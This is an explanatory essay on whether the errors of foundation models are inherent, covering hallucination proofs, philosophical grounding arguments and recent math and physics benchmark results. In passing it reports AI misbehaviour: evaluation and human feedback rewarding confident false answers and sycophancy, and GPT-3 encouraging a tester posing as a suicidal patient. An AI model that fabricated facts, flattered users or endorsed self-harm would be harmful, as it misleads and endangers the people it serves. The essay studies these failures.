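# Are the Errors of Foundation Models Inherent? Evidence on Statistical Learning, Social Understanding and Shared Failures

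## What the question is and where it came from

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are large language models, such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, which take in and produce text. Other foundation models generate images, control robots or predict protein structures.

All foundation models make mistakes. One familiar kind is the hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that three popular chatbots gave in November 2025 when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three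 were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some hold that such errors follow from the way the models learn statistical regularities in data, so further work will not remove them. Others trace the errors to choices that developers could make differently. Researchers have a similar disagreement about how much the models understand physical objects and social situations. The answer matters more than it would for most software, because many products can be built on a single model, and a fault in the model may appear in all of them.

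### How developers make a foundation model

Developers start by collecting text, images or audio from across the internet, removing duplicates and some harmful material, and putting the rest into a standard format. For a language model, they then cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model receives numbers that stand for these pieces rather than the letters themselves.

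The next step is pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its internal units, so that the right token would have had a higher probability. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so it is largest when the model gave the actual token almost no probability. This repeats for billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds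 of thousands of specialised chips.

That procedure is what people mean when they call a model "statistical" or "pattern-based". The model learns whatever regularities in the data help it to predict, without anyone writing in the rules of grammar or a list of capital cities. For example, "She lost it and was completely out of…" is likely to continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" is likely to continue with "his mind". A trigram model, the dominant kind of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Those two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model must give "her" the same probability in both, and must do the same for "his". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A current model uses the whole passage and can learn to match the pronoun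 to the subject.

"Statistical" describes a model's training target, but not how a model that meets the target well works internally. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple objective can produce complicated internal processing, though other researchers dispute this. Producing one word at a time is also weaker evidence about how these models work than it may seem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word predictions, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

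Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been specifically trained to be helpful. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also ask human raters which outputs they prefer and adjust the model to produce more like them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, they reward the model for correct ones. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

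The product that people use contains more than the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other software. Web access lets the system look up facts that were missing from a model's training data. Other companies can rent access to the same model and use it in their own products or services, such as customer service chatbots, which are called downstream applications.

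Developers share models partly because building them is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that developers have to use such a model repeatedly to justify the expense. Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, may also spread the larger model's tendencies.

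### The dispute of 2021

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the name "foundation model" in August 2021 in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report of over 200 pages by more than 100 researchers at Stanford University. Its central claim is that these models work so well for so many tasks that whole fields come to depend on a few of them. Every application built on a model then benefits from its improvements and inherits its defects. This was already happening in language processing, where nearly all the leading systems were derived from a few models such as Google's BERT. Google Search, with some four billion users, had also begun to use BERT. Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) opened with the danger of spreading built-in biases.

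An application need not inherit all the defects of the foundation model it is built on. Bommasani and colleagues also describe how developers add rules and filters downstream, and they allow that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable with such precautions. One has to measure how much of a defect reaches the application.

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the name "foundation model". They argued that a foundation is something one can rely on, as a word processor relies on an operating system to store and retrieve files. Pretrained models sometimes work impressively and otherwise fail erratically, and they saw no reason beyond hope to expect the approach to supply what was missing. They had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry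 juice, and the model continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, objected that language models lack grounding, a connection between words and the things in the world they refer to, because the models neither perceive nor act. He called them useful but "castles in the air". He did not object to pretraining, which his own group had used years before.

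Marcus and Davis also quote Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causal reasoning. Pearl asked what scientific principle would let these models escape the known theoretical limits of methods that learn only from data. His question is close to the one researchers now debate about inherent error.

Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang replied for the Stanford group in October 2021, in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021). They conceded that existing models make shaky foundations, but said that a foundation is an unfinished base and that nobody had claimed these models were the foundation of AI. They held their position on grounding, pointing to models that already trained on images with captions or on video with speech. In the original report, Bommasani and colleagues had tentatively taken a similar view, that scepticism about whether future models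 could understand language "may be premature", especially for models that train on more than text.

Both sides thought the models of 2021 were unreliable, but they disagreed about whether the approach itself was at fault or only its early products. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database. Those two failures were evidently not inherent, because by 2025 commercial systems routinely searched the web, and reasoning models from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. But the three invented meanings of "PGGB" also date from 2025, so models were still making things up.

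### Five sources of error

An error is inherent in a kind of system if it would remain in every system of that kind, regardless of data, size or training. For example, confusing "her mind" with "his mind" is inherent in trigram models but not in current ones. Much of the argument about hallucination arises because people are thinking of different kinds of system. It also helps to distinguish five sources of error.

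No computable system could avoid all errors. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a computer program that has to reproduce a function giving the one correct answer to every question. They prove that for any such program, whatever its architecture or training data, there is a computable function on which it fails infinitely often. For example, if the models and questions are numbered, the correct answer to question 7 can be defined as anything except model 7's output, and likewise for every other number. They count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, including a reply of "I don't know". The theorem does not give a failure rate, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the rate can be tiny.

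More ordinary errors arise because the training data lack the information. If no training document mentions a person's birthday, the model cannot infer it, since birthdays follow no pattern.

A gap in the data explains why the model cannot give the right date, but not why it gives a date at all. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to the training objective. A model that fits the distribution of text learns that a date follows "was born on", so it fills one in. They prove that this pressure towards falsehood exists even if the training text contains no errors and includes plenty of examples of people admitting ignorance.

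Post-training partly corrects the habit, but evaluation can reward it. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining (saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer). A model that always guesses a birthday will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same research, compares this to a multiple-choice exam on which a blank guarantees a zero. Human ratings may have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines preference data that favour agreement with the user, but cautions that earlier evidence of this effect is mostly observational.

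A system can also make an error because it never receives the context it needs, as when a patient leaves out the symptom that would have identified the illness. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK and three models from 2024. When the researchers gave the models a full written case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models to assess the same cases did so less than 34.5% of the time. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Missing context accounts for only part of the gap, because the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, and many users did not then name it themselves.

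The remedies differ from one source to the next.

| Source of error | More data | Different training | Different use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No computable system could avoid it | No | No | Partly: keep to tasks where failures are rare |
| The data lack the information | Yes, if anyone has recorded it | No, but the model can learn to abstain | Yes, if the system can search for it or ask |
| The training objective produces it | Partly: facts that recur often cause few errors | Yes, if later training teaches abstention | Partly: outside checks can catch it |
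| Post-training and evaluation reward it | No | Yes, with scoring that makes wrong answers costly | Partly: users can state the cost of a wrong answer |
| The context never reaches the system | No | Partly: the model can learn to ask | Yes |

Real errors usually have more than one cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. The training data presumably had little or nothing on the matter, pretraining favoured giving some date over none, and post-training had not taught the model to hold back. A web search might have prevented the error. The failure looks inherent if we consider only the base model, but not if the system can search or abstain. Xu and colleagues can therefore call hallucination inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues can deny that it is "an inherent LLM deficiency",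 without contradicting each other's proofs.

The list is also incomplete. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the use of tokens, a design choice that fits none of the rows well. Social mistakes are even harder to classify. If a model mistakes a joke between friends for an insult, it may have lacked information about their history, or it may have had that information and failed to use it.

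Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Philosophers can work out what understanding would require, and so which observations would count for or against it, but argument alone cannot settle whether a particular model meets the requirement. A mathematical proof covers every system that satisfies its assumptions, so disputes about the proofs are mostly about whether real systems satisfy them. Controlled experiments change one feature of a task at a time and can isolate a cause, at least for the models and tasks tested. An audit compares a working system's outputs with an outside standard to measure its error rate. Case reports establish that a failure happened in real use but give little idea how often. To learn whether different systems fail on the same cases, researchers have to measure many models side by side. Whether such overlap leaves people worse off is a further question,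 which researchers can answer with formal models of harm only under stated assumptions about how people and institutions behave. Results from one setting may not hold in another. Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the same models, an instance of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

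## Arguments about whether learning from text can give understanding

Malik's complaint that language models lack grounding belongs to an argument that philosophers began decades before such models existed. The early versions were about programs with hand-written rules, so it is unclear how much of the argument applies to a system that learns its own rules from text. The arguments also differ a good deal on whether a system that understood nothing would make more mistakes.

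### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Eventually nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

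The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the premises as Searle stated them in 1990:

1. Programs work on symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Working on symbols by their form neither amounts to having such contents nor is enough to produce them.

It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. Searle uses the room to support premise 3, and many critics attack this step. Some reply that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still understand nothing. Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a brain has no single clerk, but many small units working at once, none of which understands anything by itself. That picture is closer to a modern neural network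 than the room is. Searle replaced the room with a gymnasium full of clerks and found it just as obvious that nobody there understood Chinese. These exchanges have settled little, because each side mostly reports its intuitions about a very strange case.

Another objection to premise 3 is that form might be enough for some kinds of meaning. If a system accepts "A and B" exactly when it accepts A and accepts B, it arguably grasps everything there is to grasp about "and". On this view, a word or an internal state gets its meaning from its role among other words or states, and a model could learn such roles from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think this may be right for "and", "but" and "therefore". They do not think it works for "dog", because many different networks of relations are internally coherent, and coherence alone does not determine which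 one fits our world. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, the pattern of relations among the words would stay the same, but the two words would refer to the wrong sides.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines unfamiliar symbols with more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. The entries have meaning only for people who can read Chinese. Harnad was more hopeful than Searle, and thought a machine could overcome this problem by connecting some of its symbols to what its senses detect.

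Harnad applied the argument to ChatGPT in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog, Skywritings. People can learn most words from definitions, without direct contact with the world. Harnad and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the other words in a dictionary. But a speaker has to ground those 1,000 words by learning to recognise and handle the things they refer to, and a system that has only text cannot do that for any word.

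### The octopus and what models inherit from people

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), they define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on paper or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a learner given only text cannot work out this relation, because text contains only form.

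In their illustration, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and sends replies of its own. It has never seen a coconut, and it knows "coconut" only as a signal that tends to occur near certain other signals.

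Bender and Koller expected the octopus to be found out when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to such questions. In their retelling, the castaways may never notice the switch. The story is then only about whether the replies mean anything, and no longer describes a limit on what a model can do.

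One answer to the octopus argument is that speakers can pass on a word's reference to others. People who never met Napoleon can talk about him because they learned his name through a chain of speakers going back to people who had met him. Rhee describes how Mandelkern and Linzen, and later Koch, extend this to language models. Models learn from text in which people were already using words to refer to things, so a model's "Napoleon" may refer to Napoleon in much the way a schoolchild's does. Harnad answers that the schoolchild already has other words that are grounded directly. He says blind people can learn about colour from sighted people because they connect what they hear to their own experience of the world, which a text-only model lacks. Rhee adds that a chain of past uses does not explain how a model picks out the right Paris for a conversation, the one in France or the one in Texas.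 He concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, without human understanding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern form of the grounding problem the vector grounding problem, because neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers. They distinguish grounding in the world from four other things that people call grounding: links from words to sensory images, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, and to a database. Each of these four connects one representation to another, which does not explain how any representation connects to the world.

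The authors' post on the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared in 2026, gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. The second condition allows for error. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be wrong about it, whereas a brain cell that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake if it fires when no edge is there.

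They argue that language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Post-training for factual accuracy then favours internal states that help the model give true answers. More tentatively, they think prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move. If they are right, a hallucination is a real misrepresentation, and the three invented meanings of "PGGB" were false statements rather than meaningless strings.

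It is less clear that post-training selects for truth. Where human raters cannot check an answer, training may favour states that track what the raters like. The argument is stronger where software checks the answers. One reader of the post objected that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they guide successful behaviour, and asked what the difference was. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only the connection to the world matters here but considers the problem unsolved.

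Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. For any situation *h*, they compare the set of statements that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*), with the set that a reader would draw from the model's output, *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model is sound in that situation if *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). Any statement in *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) that falls outside *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. They call such failures intrinsic to the architecture because the model has no access of its own to the world.

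The definition does not support a claim that strong. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the model's statements will stay inside the human set, but this does not mean that some must fall outside it. A model that always declined to answer would make no statements, so none would fall outside the set.

### Bodies, actions and causes

Malik bases his objection on the embodiment hypothesis in cognitive science, which holds that intelligence develops as an agent perceives and acts on its surroundings. He lists perception, action, commonsense physics, theories of mind and language grounded in the physical world as important components, and thinks an approach that neglects many of them is unlikely to get beyond "narrow" AI. He does not think AI has to copy a baby's development. His argument is weakest in applying a hypothesis about people to machines, since the way people come to understand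 things need not be the only way.

Evidence from neuroscience partly supports Malik. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, report that the brain areas specialised for language respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence. Severe damage to those areas can leave a person's conceptual abilities intact. Casto and colleagues propose that the language areas build only a shallow representation, based on how people use words, and that deep understanding requires passing it to other areas, which deal with objects, places and other minds. They compare the shallow part to early text-only models such as GPT-2. They caution that the evidence for a role of perception and movement in understanding language is unsettled, because some effects depend strongly on the task and others have failed to replicate.

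Adding images to the training data may help less than it seems. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its data would be far richer than text, but the model would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. On their account, what matters is whether training selects internal states for guiding successful action. They think some recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, come closer to this because they train on images, language, body positions and movements together. Harnad likewise allows that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", so his objection applies to learning from text alone and not to all statistical learning.

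Pearl's challenge has a mathematical basis. Suppose half of a group of patients take a drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 40% of the others. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and the patients who took it were mild cases, 80% of whom would have recovered anyway. Both explanations would produce the same records. But if doctors gave everyone the drug, 80% would recover in the first case and 60% in the second. Neither more records of the same kind nor a larger model can determine which explanation is right. That requires an experiment or further knowledge about who took the drug and why.

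However, text contains more than passive observations. It includes reports of experiments and people's accounts of what they did and what happened, so a model can learn from a published trial that a drug works. Systems that write code, run it and see the result are also carrying out small experiments. This is consistent with Pearl's limit, because the model is using the extra information that the limit requires. If nobody has done the experiment or knows enough about the causes, neither a person nor a model that only reads can answer the causal question.

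### What would be enough

Marcus and Davis approached the matter from the other end and listed seven things that they thought a general intelligence could not do without:

1. A running record of how people and things now stand and how they got there, such as a household robot would need.
2. A large stock of knowledge that it can reuse. If most people in Warsaw speak Polish, then someone from Warsaw probably does.
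3. Reasoning about how things are related, for example that a person has mixed two juices, drunk them and is no longer thirsty.
4. Compositionality, the ability to work out what a phrase means from its parts.
5. Common sense, beginning with a basic framework of time, space and causality that includes physical objects, mental states and interpersonal interactions.
6. Reasoning from what it knows. If a mixture of two juices is not poisonous, drinking it is unlikely to kill anyone.
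7. The ability to represent and reason about human values.

They illustrated the last item with a test in which GPT-3, used as a medical adviser, told a tester posing as a suicidal patient to go ahead with suicide.

The first item is close to what researchers now call a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model is not yet understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the computer tests 641, one particular domino never falls. A perfect world model of the dominoes could explain this by the fact that none of its neighbours fell, and that none of their neighbours did either. But the whole pattern makes sense only because 641 is prime, and that fact isn't in any list of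 which dominoes fell and which stayed standing.

Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about proofs. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. In physics, someone could picture electrons jumping between the orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Including facts such as "641 is prime" in a world model might meet these objections, but Gupta and Pruthi argue that the idea of a world model would then cover almost anything and be hard to test. They claim that finding a world model inside an AI model would not show that it understands, not that AI models cannot understand.

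In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who cite the survey in a 2023 review of the debate, suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, and that a system drawing on vast numbers of statistical correlations may have a different kind from a person who relies on a few causal concepts.

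### Predictions and the record of 2026

Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so no test score could refute him. If he is right, a model could make no errors and still understand nothing, so a model's hallucinations are not evidence for his view either. Most of Harnad's argument is also about what words mean to the system rather than how well it uses them.

Other sceptics did predict how models would behave. Bender and Koller expected a model's use of language to diverge sooner or later from that of a speaker who knows what the words are about. Marcus and Davis went furthest, writing that there was "precious little" that large pretrained models could do reliably. Besides GPT-3's story about the fatal grape juice, they cited an experiment by the linguist Allyson Ettinger in which Google's BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

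By late 2026, AI agents (models equipped with software tools) had solved several important open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and the "dying percolation conjecture" that a randomly connected grid has no infinite cluster exactly at its critical density. Both have formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems.

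Chandra and colleagues tested agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. Each problem had an answer that was hard to guess and that software could check. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access, at under $3 per problem, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each agent had only one run, so small differences mean little. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers could not rule out leaks.

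Physics scores had been far lower not long before. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1% in an early evaluation on CritPt, another set of unpublished research problems. Better models may not account for all of the difference between such scores, since Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found both faulty marking and near-perfect performance.

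This record refutes, at least as a forecast, the claim that systems built on such models can do little reliably. It also counts against the view that a system without a body cannot do advanced reasoning about the physical world. The successful agents clearly have several of the items on Marcus and Davis's list, including a large stock of reusable knowledge and the ability to reason from it. But they differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Developers trained them further to reason, and they could write and run programs even without web access. Marcus and Davis had called for combining machine learning with reasoning, so they could say that the field did part of what they asked. We cannot tell from these results how far next-word prediction alone would have got.

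Weaker models still make some of the old errors, such as reusing published material without adapting it to the problem. Asked to rework the equations from a paper on five-dimensional gravity for four dimensions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper although the question specified different data. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on published physics research, likewise reports that models often complete individual derivations without meeting every requirement of the problem, and that they still apply calculations outside the conditions where the theory holds.

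These tests hardly involved Pearl's limit. The assumptions of a mathematical problem are given, and the physics problems came with known laws or a published theory, so nobody had to infer causes from records. Gupta and Pruthi's examples are harder to classify. A program that checks a proof only does what Poincaré called examining each step, but an agent that finds a new proof also has to choose which steps to take. However, Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with a simpler one that is still interesting, and that they get absorbed in details people find dull. The physicists say they cannot quantify this impression. It resembles the difference in the Bohr example between working with a theory and knowing what it is for.

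### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

Mathematics and theoretical physics suit these systems unusually well. During training, software can reward a model for correct answers millions of times without human judgment. When solving a problem, an agent can run a numerical test and discard a result that fails it, and a proof checker rejects any proof with a gap. A system can therefore make many mistakes and still deliver a correct answer. Law, medicine and personal advice often lack such checks, so the user may receive the first plausible answer.

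The information needed to solve a physics problem is also easier to supply, because the question and the published literature usually contain it, even if the problem is obscure. The history that would show how friends meant a joke may not be written down anywhere. The mathematics and physics tests did not cover the mental states and interpersonal interactions in Marcus and Davis's fifth item, so researchers have to study those separately, as they do everyday knowledge of objects.

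Skills may still transfer. A model that has learned to check its reasoning in mathematics might do the same when it gives advice, but finding out whether the advice was right would be much harder. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had set the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be correct. The physicists could settle the matter by redoing the calculation, but no such check exists when a model and a group of human raters disagree about whether a joke was an insult. Training on the raters' verdicts will teach the model to agree with them whether or not they are right.

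## Proofs that a model trained on limited data must state some falsehoods

A stranger's birthday has one right answer, which anyone with the record can check. But a model that has never seen the record cannot work out the date, however well it understands people. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well will state such facts anyway, and that one can estimate from its training data how often it will be wrong. With Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, they later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The extension appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

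The problem arises because predicting text differs from telling the truth. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write many posts like this, so a good predictor has to give them some probability. Such predictions are useful in a phone keyboard, which can suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model writes such a post on its own, choosing the name, restaurant and day, the post will almost certainly be false.

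Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model must make a certain number of errors unless its probabilities differ from the frequencies of real text. No theorem could show that every language model makes errors, because some don't. Their examples are a model that always answers "I don't know" and one that only recites its training documents, if these are all true.

### From writing to judging

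The proof starts by dividing a large set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. Real text follows a probability distribution *p*, which Kalai and colleagues assume contains no errors. The model has its own distribution, *p̂*, and err is the probability that a text it writes is an error.

They then set up a yes-or-no problem, "Is this text valid?" Half of the test items are real texts drawn from *p*, and the other half are errors picked at random. The language model itself serves as the judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|*E*|, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The share of items that this method gets wrong is err<sub>iiv</sub>, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

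err ≥ 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

To define δ, let *T* be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in *T* and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from counting two kinds of mistake. The false texts share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of it. The judge accepts a text only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. The model therefore writes any false text the judge accepts at least twice as often as that text appears in the test.

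The judge can also reject a true text. Suppose 30% of real text consists of texts to which the model gives a low probability, 1/|*E*| or less. The judge rejects them all, which adds 15 percentage points to err<sub>iiv</sub> because real text is half of the test. If δ is zero, low-probability texts also make up 30% of the model's output. There are only |*V*| valid texts, and each low-probability text accounts for at most 1/|*E*| of the output, so at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output can be both low-probability and valid. The rest of the 30% must be false. This false share is again twice the amount added to err<sub>iiv</sub>, apart from the small correction.

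One person's birthday is a good test case. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that people who write about this birthday always give the date. The table shows the formula's result for four models, along with the pretraining penalty, −log *p̂*, that each would receive when the true date came up.

| What the model does | Pretraining penalty | 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> | δ | Error rate the theorem guarantees | Actual error rate |
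|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right date | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 5.9 | 1 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always says "I don't know" | Infinite | 1 | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | Infinite | About 1 | 1 | None | 100% |

A model with no information about the date does best in pretraining by spreading its probability evenly, and it will then nearly always be wrong. Abstaining would avoid the error but bring an infinite penalty, because the model would give no probability to what people actually wrote. As the last row shows, a model with a large δ can still make errors, although the theorem no longer guarantees them.

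### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A small δ requires this match at only one threshold, and even a model that has learned nothing can achieve it. For example, a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero.

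Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose 70% of a model's output falls in *T*, but only 60% of real text does. Scaling down the probabilities of the texts in *T* and scaling up the rest would reduce the model's average penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the penalty under this rescaling has size δ, which is 0.1 here. Training moves a model down such slopes, so δ should end up close to zero if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

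Measurements on GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave its answers closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This supports the argument only indirectly, because the measurements concern four answer options rather than the theorem's δ. Still, they suggest that post-training can take a model outside the conditions under which the proof guarantees errors.

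### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is of little use without an estimate of err<sub>iiv</sub>. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and Vempala based an estimate on a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses the items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the total probability of everything that has not appeared.

If we remove one example from the training data, the fact in it is missing from the remaining data exactly when it appeared only once. The share of facts that appear once therefore indicates how often another example would contain a new fact.

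If a fact has probability *q*, it is absent from *N* examples with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so it adds *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> to the expected total probability of unseen facts. It appears exactly once with probability *Nq*(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. Dividing by *N* gives *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>, the fact's contribution to the expected share of training facts that appear exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, sr. The two contributions are almost the same when *q* is small, and their sums over all facts differ by at most 1/*N*.

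The proofs assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list, independently of the other answers. Training therefore tells the model nothing about the answer to an unseen question, and the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats that answer as if it were drawn after training, when the model already accepts some answers and rejects others. If the model rejects every answer, it misses the right one, and if it accepts every answer, it accepts all the wrong ones. Whichever answers it accepts, its expected error rate on the yes-or-no problem is one half. For unseen questions, 2·err<sub>iiv</sub> is therefore about 1, and over all questions it is about equal to the singleton rate.

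With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method then satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*<sub>c</sub>| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of wrong answers to question *c* and the minimum is taken over all questions. The 2 counts the valid responses, namely the right answer and "I don't know". The term with *N* allows for an unlucky sample. The constants are the same in the preprint and in *Nature*.

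Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, and that there are a billion training examples. Then

err ≥ 0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 10<sup>9</sup>)/√10<sup>9</sup> − δ ≈ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 0.189 − δ.

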